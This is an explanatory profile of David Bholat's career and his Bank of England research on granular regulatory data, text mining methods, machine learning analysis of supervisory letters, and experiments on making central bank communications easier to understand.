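# David Bholat's career and his work on data and machine learning at the Bank of England

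## Who is David Bholat, and what posts has he held?

David Bholat works on data science and artificial intelligence in finance. He spent about a decade at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, where he rose to senior manager in Advanced Analytics, its data science division. He later headed data science at Barclays UK, and he now directs professional and financial services at Faculty, a London AI company that the consultancy Accenture bought in March 2026.

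Researchers know Bholat mainly for his work at the Bank of England. His entry in EconPapers, an online index of economics research, lists 103 citations for a 2019 article on making central bank messages easier to understand and 93 for a 2015 handbook on text mining. No other item under his name has more than 20.

### The Bank, its regulators and its methods

The Bank of England's paper *The Bank’s data and analytics strategy* defines the Bank's mission as keeping money and the financial system stable for the public good. The Bank sets interest rates, and since 2013 it has also housed the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. A separate regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), oversees how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

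Advanced Analytics provides data science to the rest of the Bank. According to the Bank of England's *Data and analytics*, the division answers policy questions and handles data too large or complex for ordinary tools, and the Bank's data staff come from fields including physics, computer science, linguistics and psychology. Another area of the Bank collects much of the data through 35 statistical collections and more than 200 regulatory ones, which together bring in over a billion data points a year.

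Machine learning and text mining recur in Bholat's work at the Bank of England. Machine learning uses statistical algorithms that learn from data to make predictions or find patterns. Text mining turns writing into quantities that a computer can analyse, usually starting with word counts. In *Text mining for central banks*, Bholat, Hansen and colleagues (2015) give two reasons for using it: a computer can get through far more text than any person has time to read, and it may pick up patterns that readers miss because they expect something else.

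The handbook also distinguishes supervised from unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, a researcher sorts some documents into classes by hand, such as "warning" and "routine", and the algorithm learns which words go with each class so that it can sort the rest. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm groups unlabelled documents or words by statistical similarity, and the researcher has to work out what the groups mean.

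### Education and early writing

Bholat holds a bachelor's degree from Georgetown University, master's degrees from the London School of Economics (LSE) and London Business School, and a doctorate from the University of Chicago. The degree levels come from *David Bholat*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. The University of Essex's *Dr David Bholat* page lists the same four universities and professional qualifications from three finance bodies, the CFA Institute, PRMIA and CISI. Neither profile gives a subject or year for any degree.

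Only his Fulbright fellowship, a US government international exchange award, has a firm date. The author note to his November 2009 essay *How would Adam Smith fix the financial crisis?* lists him as a visiting Fulbright scholar at the LSE. When he gave a public lecture on the same subject at Gresham College in London in June 2010, the college listed both Chicago and the LSE as his affiliations.

The essay is about banking crises rather than data science. Bholat observes that these crises keep happening under very different monetary arrangements. He cites a World Bank count of 117 systemic crises in 93 countries between the late 1970s and the end of the century, and six American crises between 1873 and 1907, in the age of the gold standard. He reasons that if crises are that common, the exotic mortgage products of the 2000s cannot be the whole explanation. He blames the older practice of keeping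 only a fraction of deposits in cash and creating new money through lending, which he says feeds booms and deepens slumps.

He then offers three remedies in what he takes to be Smith's spirit. First, banks should hold cash against every deposit that customers can withdraw on demand. To avoid a fire sale of assets, the US Federal Reserve could lend banks the missing reserves and let them repay over, for instance, forty years at a rate tied to inflation. Second, financial institutions should ideally be run by their customers and employees rather than by outside shareholders. Third, the law should forbid contracts on things nobody can deliver, such as financial indices.

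In support of customer ownership, Bholat cites the failure of 27.7 percent of investor-owned American banks in 1933, compared with 0.8 percent of savings and loan associations, nearly all of which were mutuals (firms owned by their customers). Banks and savings associations also did different kinds of business, so ownership may account for only part of the gap.

The appeal to Smith is weaker, and the proposals are better read as Bholat's own. Bholat concedes that Smith never proposed a full cash reserve, but argues that Smith assumed banks already kept one. His main evidence is Smith's praise of the Bank of Amsterdam. Yet he also quotes Smith's admiration for paper money as a way for a country to avoid tying up its wealth in gold and silver, and that benefit disappears if a bank holds metal against every note.

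Bholat had already done research in the Bank of England's archives by then. In one footnote, he reports that gold backed only about 2 percent of the Bank's notes in the late nineteenth century, supposedly the high point of the gold standard. He later returned to the Bank's nineteenth-century records as a member of its staff.

In 2012 and 2013 Bholat returned to the question of ownership. The essay had used Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that collapsed in the financial crisis, as its example of what happens when a customer-owned building society becomes a company with traded shares. After a working paper in 2012, Bholat and Joanna Gray, a professor at Newcastle University, built a full article on the case, *Organizational form as a source of systemic risk* (2013). Systemic risk is the danger that trouble at some institutions brings down the whole financial system, and analysts usually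 trace it to banks' size, complexity and links to one another. Bholat and Gray wanted to add the legal form of the firm to that list. They argue that the danger grows when one form comes to dominate a retail market, as the listed company did in British banking around 2000.

Bholat may have held a post at Newcastle University. The page *Browsing publications by David Bholat* in the university's research repository lists him among "Newcastle Authors" for work from 2011 to 2013, including an article on the anthropology of finance and one with Gray and Alison Dunn on hedge funds and human rights. None of his later biographies mentions Newcastle, so any role he had there, and its dates, remain unknown.

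### At the Bank of England

Bholat's starting date at the Bank is also uncertain. According to The Org, he spent a decade there. He was still at the Bank in April 2021 and was writing for Faculty by May 2024, after a period at Barclays, so a full decade would have begun between 2011 and 2014. His 2013 article about an event on regulatory data that the Bank hosted that year is consistent with this range. In an interview for Faculty's *Meet the team* (2024), Bholat said his career began at the time of the 2007–08 crisis and described his first jobs as data and analytical roles, but did not name his employers in those years.

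According to The Org's profile, Bholat also founded Advanced Analytics. In the Bank of England's *Big data and central banks* (2015), an article under his name, he instead attributed the division to "New Approach to Data and Analysis", an initiative in the Bank's Strategic Plan. The Bank launched that plan on 18 March 2014, after six months of work by its executive committee (Bank of England, 2014).

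The new division's first head was Paul Robinson, not Bholat. On 2 July 2014, Milliken, Sharma and Rebelo reported for Reuters that the Bank had hired Robinson, previously head of foreign exchange research at Barclays, to run its new data unit and report to the chief economist, Andy Haldane. His title was head of advanced analytics, and he was to have a small team of existing Bank staff, according to IBTimes' *Bank of England Forms New Economic Data Unit Under Andy Haldane*.

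Bholat may well have been one of those internal recruits, though no public record confirms it. He was certainly in the division by 9 March 2015, when an article he signed as one of its members was published. His title in those years also suggests that he had a junior role. The trade publication Central Banking billed him as a senior analyst in Advanced Analytics at an online forum on 28 September, but does not give the year. He spoke there of text mining supervisors' letters as work in progress, and the resulting paper came out in 2017, so the forum took place in 2017 at the latest.

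According to an author note in Faculty's *AI in Financial Services* (2024), Bholat "led and launched" machine learning, data science and analytical functions at Barclays and the Bank. This is less specific than The Org's account. It could refer to teams or lines of work within a division that someone else headed, and it is consistent with everything the Bank published. On the evidence, Bholat was an early member of Advanced Analytics who later became one of its managers. Calling him its founder overstates his role, unless the word means only that he helped build the division in its first years.

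Bholat had been promoted to senior manager in Advanced Analytics by 15 April 2021, though the date of his promotion is not public. The author note to Bruegel's *The impact of COVID-19 on artificial intelligence in banking* (2021), which he wrote with three colleagues, gives this title. It also lists him as a visiting scholar in 2019 at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels.

Some websites still list him as working at the Bank. His entry in RePEc, the main bibliographic database for economics, gives the Bank as his only affiliation. Authors maintain these entries themselves, and the copy on EconPapers shows that his was last updated on 11 May 2021, so the affiliation is out of date. Bruegel's profile of him also gives his old title, and the only work it features is the 2021 article.

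### Barclays, Faculty and Essex

Bholat moved to Barclays at some point in the three years after that article. *David Bholat*, an undated author note from American Banker, describes him as a former head of data science for Barclays UK whose field is AI and machine learning. According to The Org, he managed a team that used machine learning to raise revenue. Neither source gives his start or end date. The American Banker note also lists him as a non-executive director of the London Community Credit Union, a customer-owned lender, a role that fits his early writing.

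By 30 May 2024 he was writing on Faculty's behalf about how financial firms could use their text data. His title there has varied. In September 2024 Faculty called him director of its consumer and financial services units, while the author note on Central Banking's page *David Bholat* gives "director for financial services". In December 2025 Faculty (2025) said he led its financial services team and gave his title as "Director for Professional and Financial Services".

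Accenture then bought Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported the agreement on 6 January 2026, and Accenture completed the purchase on 16 March (Accenture, 2026). More than 400 Faculty staff joined Accenture, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, became Accenture's chief technology officer as well. Accenture's announcement does not mention Bholat.

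He seems to have kept his post through the sale. In *Waters Wavelength Podcast Ep. 355*, Wong and Malakian introduce him as Faculty's director for professional and financial services. The episode's page has no date, but seven episodes earlier the weekly programme covered FIA Boca, a derivatives industry conference held each March. The interview therefore probably took place around May 2026, some weeks after Accenture took over. No public source shows whether he has also taken an Accenture title.

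Besides his job at Faculty, Bholat is a visiting fellow in the economics department at the University of Essex. The university's biography of him mentions his work at Faculty but gives no dates for the fellowship, which may have begun before he joined the company. The only publication listed on the page is a 2016 paper, written with four co-authors while he was at the Bank, on how regulators and accountants treat loans that borrowers have stopped repaying.

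## How did work on regulatory data lead him to text mining?

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to ask banks and insurers for far more detailed data. Banks had to report their large exposures by counterparty, and firms that traded derivatives had to report individual transactions. Specialists call such data granular because it covers individual items, such as each loan or security, instead of totals. The Bank of England gained much easier access to this data in 2013, when it took over bank supervision through the PRA.

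Bholat was then working in the Bank's Statistics and Regulatory Data Division, which collected the returns. In *The future of central bank data*, Bholat (2013) wrote that the division used to handle about 40 statistical forms. The PRA brought roughly 250 more from the Financial Services Authority, the regulator it partly replaced. Many of the forms overlapped, and Bholat doubted that the division could keep training one or two specialists for each.

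His article introduces a journal issue that grew out of a seminar at the Bank in January 2013. Its main idea is a distinction between metrics and data. A metric, such as a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, is a figure the bank calculates from its many positions. Data, in Bholat's stricter sense, describe the positions themselves, including the counterparty, amount, currency, governing law and repayment date. A regulator who holds the positions can build a new measure whenever conditions change, which isn't possible with the metric alone.

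His example was Northern Rock, the lender he had written about with Gray. In early 2007 it reported mortgage arrears at no more than half the industry average, and equity analysts praised its low costs. After the run on the bank that year, the same low costs looked like a sign that it had spent too little on managing risk. The case shows that respected metrics can miss a failing bank. It is weaker evidence for his remedy, loan-by-loan data, because Bholat also says that Northern Rock's lending standards were generally solid, so the data would have shown a supervisor mostly sound loans. He acknowledged that even a real-time feed might come too late, because the bank would already have taken on the exposure.

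### Collecting the data once

On 2 and 3 July 2014 the Bank held an event called "Big Data and Central Banks" for about 50 of its staff and 25 delegates from foreign central banks. Bholat set out the case for a different way of collecting data in his report on the event, *Big data and central banks* (Bank of England, 2015).

Suppose one team at a central bank wants to know a firm's liquid assets, meaning those it can sell quickly at little loss. The team designs a form with a single box for the total. Another team also counts shares in money market funds as liquid, so it designs a second form. The firm now reports nearly the same figures twice, but the central bank still can't tell how much of either total is central government debt and how much is municipal debt without sending another request.

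Several speakers wanted to collect data on individual holdings once and let each team add them up in its own way. One speaker's central bank had moved to exposure-by-exposure reporting after a financial crisis in which its totals were too incomplete and inconsistent for it to find the weak points.

Databases are laborious to combine because they store records in different formats. The law could be a harder barrier, since legislation sometimes lets a central bank use data only for a stated purpose, and its monetary economists may therefore have no right to figures that its supervisors hold. Another speaker's central bank had detailed data on its banks' exposures to domestic counterparties but nothing comparable on foreign ones. And if each department collected granular data under its own definitions, the old inconsistencies would return.

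Bholat and a small team at the Bank had already tried to write common definitions. *Modelling metadata in central banks* (Bholat, 2016) describes their pilot on three forms, which covered interest rates, the sectors of a bank's customers and currency mismatches. The team rewrote each of the 690 boxes on these forms as a list of attributes. For example, the attributes of one box were balance, liability, euros, repurchase agreement, UK resident and non-profit sector.

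The 690 boxes needed only 44 kinds of attribute. Twelve kinds appeared on more than one form, and those twelve made up 78.1 percent of the 5,312 entries the team recorded. Forms that look quite different can therefore cover much the same information. It is less clear whether the Bank could have scrapped them, because the sample was small and depended on which analysts had time to spare, and the team wrote its queries for a hypothetical database, not for real bank records.

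Much of the difficulty lay in the wording. One form classed a deposit as retail if the customer had accepted an advertised rate, while another classed it by who the customer was. "Shares" in a credit union are close to bank deposits, unlike shares on the stock market. The British call their government bonds gilts. Bholat calls these problems polysemy, where one word has several meanings, and synonymy, where several words have the same meaning. He cites both again in his text mining handbook as reasons why word counts mislead.

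Contracts gave him a more direct reason to be interested in text. A loan's value can depend on clauses that don't appear on a balance sheet, and as early as 2013 he raised the problem of making millions of pages of legal agreements searchable for regulators. His 2015 report adds the example of Greece. Most Greek bonds lacked a clause that would have let a majority of creditors impose a write-down on a dissenting minority, which helps explain why the European Central Bank bought Greek debt.

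In 2011 the statistics division set up a group to plan a single store of granular data. Part of that group became the original core of Advanced Analytics, the division Bholat belonged to by 2015.

### Theory first or data first

In his 2015 report, Bholat also wrote that central banks had mostly relied on deduction, which starts from a general theory and then tests it against data. His example is the equation MV = PQ, in which the quantity of money times the speed at which it circulates equals the price level times the quantity of goods and services bought. If an economist assumes that the speed is stable, more money should bring inflation, and figures on money and prices can be used to test that prediction.

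Induction starts from the data and looks for a theory to explain them. Bholat thought it might protect researchers from looking only for evidence that suits them. One speaker at the 2014 event gave an example from the American subprime crisis. Detailed mortgage data showed that defaults had spiked before borrowers' low introductory "teaser" rates expired, although many commentators assumed that borrowers defaulted when those rates ended and their payments jumped.

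The example is good support for using granular data but weaker support for induction. It rules out one explanation without supplying another, and an economist could have reached the same result deductively by testing the popular theory against the dates of default. Both approaches require records of individual loans.

Bholat was most interested in abduction, which he treats as a form of induction. In abduction, the researcher looks for the best explanation of one particular puzzle without claiming that it holds elsewhere. Bholat thought the crisis had made room for this approach by discrediting models meant to explain how all economies work.

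He cautioned in a footnote that theory shapes how people measure data and which categories they record it in. In his own pilot, for example, a column headed "retail deposits" depended on someone's idea of what makes a deposit retail. He also noted in the footnote that anyone who reads a cause into a correlation brings prior beliefs to it.

Bholat and colleagues applied this distinction to text. They class searches for words chosen in advance as deductive, and methods that find themes in a set of documents as abductive. Most of the handbook covers unsupervised methods because, they write, these suit the Bank's "big data" outlook, and they cite Bholat's 2015 report on this point. That citation is the clearest evidence that his work on regulatory data shaped his approach to text mining.

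### From words to counts

Bholat had three co-authors on the handbook. Stephen Hansen had analysed transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings with topic models, Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey of the LSE had studied central banks with text analysis software, and Pedro Santos worked at the Bank.

Their primer begins by counting words. The phrase "Promoting the good of the people of the United Kingdom" has ten words, seven of them distinct. "The" occurs three times and "of" twice, so the word counts form the list (1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1). Researchers call this a bag of words because it ignores word order. A collection of documents becomes a table with a row for each term and a column for each document. Such tables grow quickly. One built from a speech by the Bank's governor and a newspaper story about the same event had 906 rows, and 42 percent of its counts were zero.

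Pre-processing shrinks the table. The researcher drops very common words, puts everything in lower case and reduces words to their stems, so that "banking" and "bank" count as one term. Each step can destroy information. Lower case turns "US" into "us" and makes "Bank", meaning the Bank of England, identical to "bank".

The simplest way to analyse the text is a Boolean search, which marks each document 1 if it meets a condition and 0 if it does not. The economists Baker, Bloom and Davis used this method to build an index of policy uncertainty, counting newspaper articles that mentioned uncertainty, the economy and a policy term such as "deficit" or "white house". The Bank used a similar method around the 2014 Scottish independence referendum to monitor Twitter for combinations of words that might signal a run on Scottish banks.

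A dictionary method measures how often a document uses words from a chosen list. If the list is "labour", "wage" and "employ", and these stems occur 10 times in a 500-word text, the score is 10/500, or 0.02. With lists of positive and negative words, the same calculation gives a measure of sentiment, but it can easily give the wrong result. The handbook has a paragraph that praises a building society's chief executive, analysts, services and efficiency, then ends by calling the society a total failure. A count of positive and negative words would still rate the society favourably.

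Raw counts also give too much weight to words that turn up everywhere. The usual correction is a weight called tf.idf:

(1 + log tf) × log(D/df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, D is the number of documents and df is the number of documents that contain the word. The logarithm in the first bracket limits the effect of repetition. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs 100 times gets about 5.6 times the weight of one that occurs once. The second part gives rarer words more weight, and a word found in every document gets zero weight because log(D/df) = log 1 = 0. Loughran and McDonald found that this weighting made general-purpose word lists work much better on financial texts, where supposedly negative words such as "tax" and "liability" are routine.

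### Why counts mislead when documents are compared

To measure how alike two documents are, a researcher can treat each list of counts as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖)

The top line multiplies the matching counts and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows, so a long document and a short one can still score as similar. With word counts, the result runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

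Bholat and colleagues give two pairs of invented texts for which this measure goes wrong. In one pair, both texts are about education, and their counts for the words "school", "university", "college", "teacher" and "professor" are (0, 5, 5, 1, 2) and (10, 0, 0, 4, 0). Only "teacher" appears in both, so the numerator is 1 × 4 = 4. The lengths are √55 and √116, and the cosine is 4/79.9, or about 0.05. The texts look almost unrelated despite their shared subject because one uses "university" where the other uses "school".

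In the other pair, one text is about animals and the other about war. The counts for "tank", "marine", "frog", "animal", "navy" and "war" are (5, 5, 3, 2, 0, 0) in the first text and (5, 5, 0, 0, 4, 3) in the second. The dot product is 25 + 25 = 50 and the vector lengths are √63 and √75, so the cosine is about 0.73. The texts look similar only because both use "tank" and "marine", though the words mean different things in each.

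Tf.idf weighting does not fix the measure. If each pair made up a whole collection, every shared word would appear in both documents and get a weight of zero, so both pairs would score 0. That happens to be right for the pair on animals and war, but it understates the similarity of the education texts even more.

### Topic models and classifiers

Topic models are based on the assumption that hidden themes connect the words. Latent Semantic Analysis applies singular value decomposition, a technique from matrix algebra, to the table of counts to find the combinations of words that explain most of the variation between documents. The researcher keeps the strongest combinations, discards the rest as quirks of word choice, and compares documents on what remains. Two texts alone would not be enough to link "school" and "university", but in a large collection where both appear with the same words,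 they will tend to fall into the same combination, and the two education texts move closer together.

Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) replaces these combinations with probabilities. Each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. The model assumes that each word is generated by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then drawing a word from that topic. The probability of a word in a document is therefore the topic's share of the document times the word's share of the topic, summed over all topics.

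In the handbook's example, speaker A spends two-thirds of the time on topic 1 and speaker B two-thirds on topic 2. If "rate" makes up 3 percent of topic 1 and 6 percent of topic 2, it should make up about 4 percent of A's words and 5 percent of B's. In practice the algorithm works backwards from the words to the topics and mixtures most likely to have produced them.

LDA can handle a word with more than one meaning, such as "tank", because it allows a word to belong to several topics. If "tank" is equally common in the war topic and the animal topic, and a document is 90 percent about war, then each "tank" in it has a 90 percent chance of being the military kind. LDA does not name the topics, so Hansen and two co-authors had to look at the words in the Federal Reserve topics to see that topic 25 was about inflation and topic 40 was about risk.

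Their study found that committee members' contributions became more alike after the Federal Reserve began publishing its transcripts. Kevin Warsh cited this literature in a 2014 review that recommended the Bank of England disclose more about its deliberations.

The handbook treats supervised learning only briefly, with Naive Bayes as the main example. It gives each new document the class c with the highest value of

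P(c) × P(w₁|c) × P(w₂|c) × … × P(wₙ|c)

P(c) is the share of the labelled documents in that class, and P(w|c) is the word's share of all the words in the class. The method is naive because it treats words as independent of one another, which they are not. If "London" never occurs in the training text for a London bank, its probability is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Adding 1 to every count fixes this. With a 2,000-word training text and a 3,000-word vocabulary, "London" then gets a probability of 1/5,000.

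### What language models changed

Bank staff now have tools that account for word order and context. Bucur and Hill (2025), in *All shocks are different*, point out that word lists fail on sentences such as "It is not good that inflation is increasing". They used a language model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences that mean the same thing in different words get similar numbers, which deals with synonymy, and the surrounding words help distinguish the two kinds of tank.

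A GPT model then labelled a sample of the sentences by topic and sentiment, and the authors trained simple classifiers on those labels. This is still supervised learning as the handbook described it, but embeddings replace word counts and a language model replaces the human labeller.

Bucur and Hill applied the method to the regular economic reports of the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. Around the 2008 crisis, the British reports were gloomier about banking and the Japanese reports were gloomier about production and consumption. Bucur and Hill also warn that ready-made models can give wrong results on economic text. A model trained on financial news may have learned to treat rising numbers as good, because the rises in such news are usually in profits or share prices.

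*EcoFinBench* (Ahrens, Gorduza and McMahon, 2025), a Bank working paper, compared how well old and new methods sort texts into positive, neutral and negative. The table gives average F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms; 100 is perfect. FinBERT is a language model adapted to finance.

| Method | Federal Reserve draft statements | Financial tweets | Financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
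| Always choosing the commonest class | 28.8 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| Simple finance word list | 63.3 | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| LDA, best version | 77.7 | 26.4 | 63.7 |
| tf.idf word counts with logistic regression | 92.4 | 67.8 | 82.9 |
| FinBERT | 96.0 | 81.5 | 94.7 |

The dictionary method has held up worst. On financial news it did slightly worse than always choosing the most common class. Weighted word counts, which are just as old, came close to FinBERT on the draft statements. On a small set of long Federal Reserve texts, where every method did poorly, they scored 25.6 with logistic regression against FinBERT's 29.0, but the best of several more flexible classifiers raised their score to 42.1. The scores may understate LDA's usefulness a little, since it looks for themes and was not designed to detect sentiment. But they weaken the handbook's claim that such methods let the data lead, because the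 researcher has to choose the number of topics, and on the draft statements LDA's score rose from 40.1 with 5 topics to 77.7 with 1,000.

Ahrens and colleagues left out generative models like GPT, partly because of their cost, but other Bank staff have been using them. In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) tested embeddings from small generative models on 17 sentence-classification tasks. An institution can run such models on its own computers, which is useful for a central bank with confidential documents, such as the supervisors' letters that Bholat went on to study.

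In *Narratives under the microscope*, Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov used large language models to analyse transcripts of the Bank's interest-rate meetings between 2015 and 2017. They extracted each policymaker's views on growth and inflation, and the reasons given for each decision. A topic model could have shown how much each member talked about inflation, but not whether they thought it was too high.

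Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) went beyond text mining in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*. They asked GPT-3.5 for views on inflation, as if the model were a member of the public, and compared the answers with the Bank's household survey.

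## What did his research at the Bank find?

Bholat's main text mining study used letters that supervisors write to banks. Once a year, the PRA staff who oversee a bank present its biggest risks to a panel of senior managers, then write to the bank's board to explain those risks and list what the PRA expects it to do about them. In *Sending firm messages* (2017), Bholat and his Bank of England colleagues James Brookes, Chris Cai, Katy Grundy and Jakob Lund tested whether the wording of these confidential letters varied with the riskiness of the bank.

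The PRA letters dated from 2014 and 2015. The authors also compared them with letters that the PRA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had sent before 2007. The collection was small. *New methods and advanced analytics at the Bank of England*, a conference presentation by Brookes, Joseph and Walczak (2018), gives the percentage of section headings on each subject in the 2015 letters, and these percentages fit a total of 324 headings. Letters of this kind usually have several headings, so there were probably far fewer than 324 letters for that year.

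The PRA scores each bank on two scales. Its category, from 1 to 5, reflects how much damage its failure would do, with category 1 for the largest and most complex banks. Its stage in the "Proactive Intervention Framework" reflects how close it is to failing, from stage 1 (low risk) to stage 5 (already being wound up). Bholat and his co-authors compared letters to category 1 banks with letters to categories 2 to 4, and letters to banks at stages 1 and 2 with letters to those at stages 3 and 4. They left out stage 5 and category 5, which consists largely of credit unions under different rules.

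They measured 25 features of each letter, in five groups:

- complexity, such as the length of the letter and its use of subordinate clauses
- sentiment, such as the balance of positive and negative words
- directiveness, such as the use of "should", "must" and "expect"
- formality, such as whether the greeting was typed or handwritten
- forward-looking language, such as verbs about the future

### How a random forest sorts letters

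Bholat and his co-authors used a random forest, a supervised method that combines many decision trees. In a blog post about the study, Bholat and Brookes explain it with an invented tree. The first branch separates letters with typed greetings from those with handwritten ones. The next splits the typed letters by length, and the tree predicts that those above 1,500 words went to category 1 banks. Branching stops when no remaining split helps.

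A single tree can easily fit quirks of the letters it was grown on. The forest reduces this problem by making the trees different. Each tree is grown on its own random sample of letters and, in the paper's example, considers only a random 5 of the 25 features at each branch, so weaker features can also contribute.

The forest had 2,000 trees. To test it, the researchers had each tree classify only the letters left out of its sample, then took the majority vote for each letter. If the samples were drawn with replacement, as is usual, each tree would leave out about 37 percent of the letters, so roughly 740 trees would vote on each one. The researchers repeated the process 100 times and averaged the results.

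Accuracy was typically 90 percent. How impressive that is depends on the share of letters that went to category 1 banks. If it was 10 percent, a rule that always guessed "not category 1" would also be right 90 percent of the time. If it was 50 percent, the same rule would be right only half the time.

A forest can also rank the features. One common method, which Brookes and colleagues describe for another project at the Bank, adds up how much each feature reduces errors at the branches that use it. A high rank means a feature helps tell the groups apart, but it doesn't show which group has more of it, so a researcher still has to compare the letters.

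### What the letters revealed

Bholat and his co-authors expected riskier banks to get letters that were more complex, more negative and more directive. Riskier banks did get more complex letters, and letters to banks closer to failure also used more vocabulary associated with high risk. But letters to category 1 banks were no more negative than the others.

The result on directiveness was the opposite of what they expected. Letters to category 1 banks and letters to banks nearer failure were both less directive and less formal than the letters used for comparison. Letters to category 1 banks often opened with a handwritten greeting to a named person. A possible reason is that supervisors spend more time with these banks and give more of their instructions in person, but the letters alone can't confirm it.

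The finding about risk vocabulary mainly shows that supervisors were consistent, because the stage score and the letter come out of the same annual meeting. They could still have been wrong about which banks were in danger.

The PRA's letters were more directive and forward-looking than the FSA's, and Bholat and Brookes add that they were more complex and formal. The evidence for greater formality is less consistent. The 2018 presentation does not list it among the differences, and the summary of the original paper mentions only that the PRA's letters were more directive and forward-looking.

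The PRA also tailored many more headings to the individual bank. In 2015, capital adequacy was the most common subject, with 13.9 percent of headings, followed by risk management and controls (10.8 percent) and liquidity (9.9 percent). Planning for a bank's recovery or orderly closure, a major concern of regulators after the crisis, accounted for 9.3 percent.

Bholat and colleagues attribute the change in style to the shift in British supervision after the crisis. That is plausible, but the comparison is also between two organisations with their own templates and writing habits. It skips the years from 2007 to 2013, so it can't show whether the style changed soon after the crisis or only when the PRA took over.

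Bholat and Brookes returned to the letters in a journal article, *Text mining letters from financial regulators to firms they supervise* (2019). They added a second method, logistic ridge regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the probability p that a letter belongs to a group, such as letters to category 1 banks, from a weighted sum of its features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

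Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. When there are few letters and the features overlap, the weights can become erratic. If long letters also have many subordinate clauses, for instance, the regression might give one feature a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative one. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty, λ(b₁² + … + bₖ²), to the error it minimises. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero.

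The regression gives each feature a positive or negative weight, which shows the direction of a difference, while the forest can pick up thresholds and combinations that a weighted sum misses. The article reports that letters to high-impact firms used more evaluative, judgment-based language and were more forward-looking. It also repeats the finding that the PRA was more directive and forward-looking than the FSA.

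Neither method measures the quality of supervision. A letter can be firm and clear about the wrong risk, and a bank can ignore good advice. In their blog post, Bholat and Brookes link the new style to a 2016/2017 survey in which 91 percent of firms agreed that they were clear about what the PRA expected of them. But the firms were rating their own regulator, and without a comparable figure for the FSA, the survey can't show that the change in style made expectations clearer.

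Testing whether supervision works requires data on what banks did afterwards. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) used differences in supervisory strictness during the financial crisis that did not depend on the banks' condition. Stricter supervision led banks to recognise more losses and pay smaller dividends, and made closure more likely and faster.

### Testing how the Bank writes to the public

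Bholat's most cited article, *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2018), came from an experiment with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies research on behaviour to public policy. In November 2017, the Bank began publishing a plain-English "Visual Summary" of its quarterly Inflation Report alongside the traditional "Monetary Policy Summary". Bholat and his colleagues tested both, along with two versions of their own. His co-authors were Nida Broughton and Janna Ter Meer of the Behavioural Insights Team, and Alice Parker and Eryk Walczak of the Bank.

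One of the new versions was the Visual Summary cut to half its length. The other, the "Relatable Summary", addressed readers as "you", replaced "inflation" with "rising prices", and explained the interest-rate decision through prices, pay and jobs. It also had an interactive chart of unemployment in the reader's region.

The researchers measured difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

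0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

For example, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 9.9. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so a short but unfamiliar term such as "gilt" counts as easy.

In April and May 2018, 2,275 people completed the experiment online. The sample matched the UK population by age, gender, income and region. Each person read one randomly assigned version and answered five questions about it, such as what was happening to prices and unemployment. In two further questions, they had to apply the inflation forecast to a £100 weekly grocery bill and a £100 daily wage. The correct answer to both was £102 to £103.

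| Version | Words | Reading grade | Average score out of 5 | Grocery question correct | Wage question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary Policy Summary | 879 | 15.26 | 2.0 | 26.5% | 25.3% |
| Visual Summary | 1,069 | 7.34 | 2.5 | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Reduced Text Summary | 535 | 6.18 | 2.6 | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Relatable Summary | 407 | 4.98 | 2.85 | 58.3% | 40.4% |

About one in eight readers of the Monetary Policy Summary got four or five questions right, compared with one in four for the Visual Summary and one in three for the Relatable Summary. Cutting the text alone made no statistically significant difference to scores compared with the Visual Summary. People who followed economic news at least weekly scored no better than the rest, though they were more likely to say they had understood.

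The gain on the grocery question probably overstates what people learned. The Relatable Summary explained 2 percent inflation by its effect on a £100 basket of goods and services, which is almost the same as the question. The wage question was less like the example, and the gain over the Monetary Policy Summary was 15 percentage points, about half the gain on the grocery question. Most readers of the best version still got the wage question wrong.

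The summaries affected readers' trust less than their understanding. The Relatable Summary raised trust in the information by a small but statistically significant amount, and the other versions did not. The Relatable Summary also improved people's view of the Bank by 0.28 points on a five-point scale compared with the Monetary Policy Summary. When asked to explain their ratings, some of the less trusting readers said they distrusted financial institutions in general, which clearer writing is unlikely to change.

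Of the people who started the Monetary Policy Summary, 78 percent completed it, compared with 86 percent for the Relatable Summary. If those who quit found the text hardest, their absence would have raised the Monetary Policy Summary's average and made the true gap look smaller. The five questions could have widened the gap, because their wording was closer to that of the three simpler versions. Bholat and his co-authors point out that the Relatable Summary still beat the Visual Summary, so wording can't account for all of the improvement.

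### Simpler words or better pictures?

The first experiment changed several things at once. The journal version, *Enhancing central bank communications using simple and relatable information* by Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2019), tested some of those changes separately. In slides with the same title, Ter Meer, Broughton and colleagues (2019) report two experiments with 4,521 adults in total.

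For the second experiment, the researchers made four 879-word texts, in technical or plain language, with or without visuals. Readers of the technical text averaged 2.11 correct answers without visuals and 2.22 with them. For the plain text, the averages were 2.43 and 2.50. Plain language added about 0.3 points and visuals about 0.1, but only the first gain was statistically significant. Readers did not trust any of the four versions more than the others.

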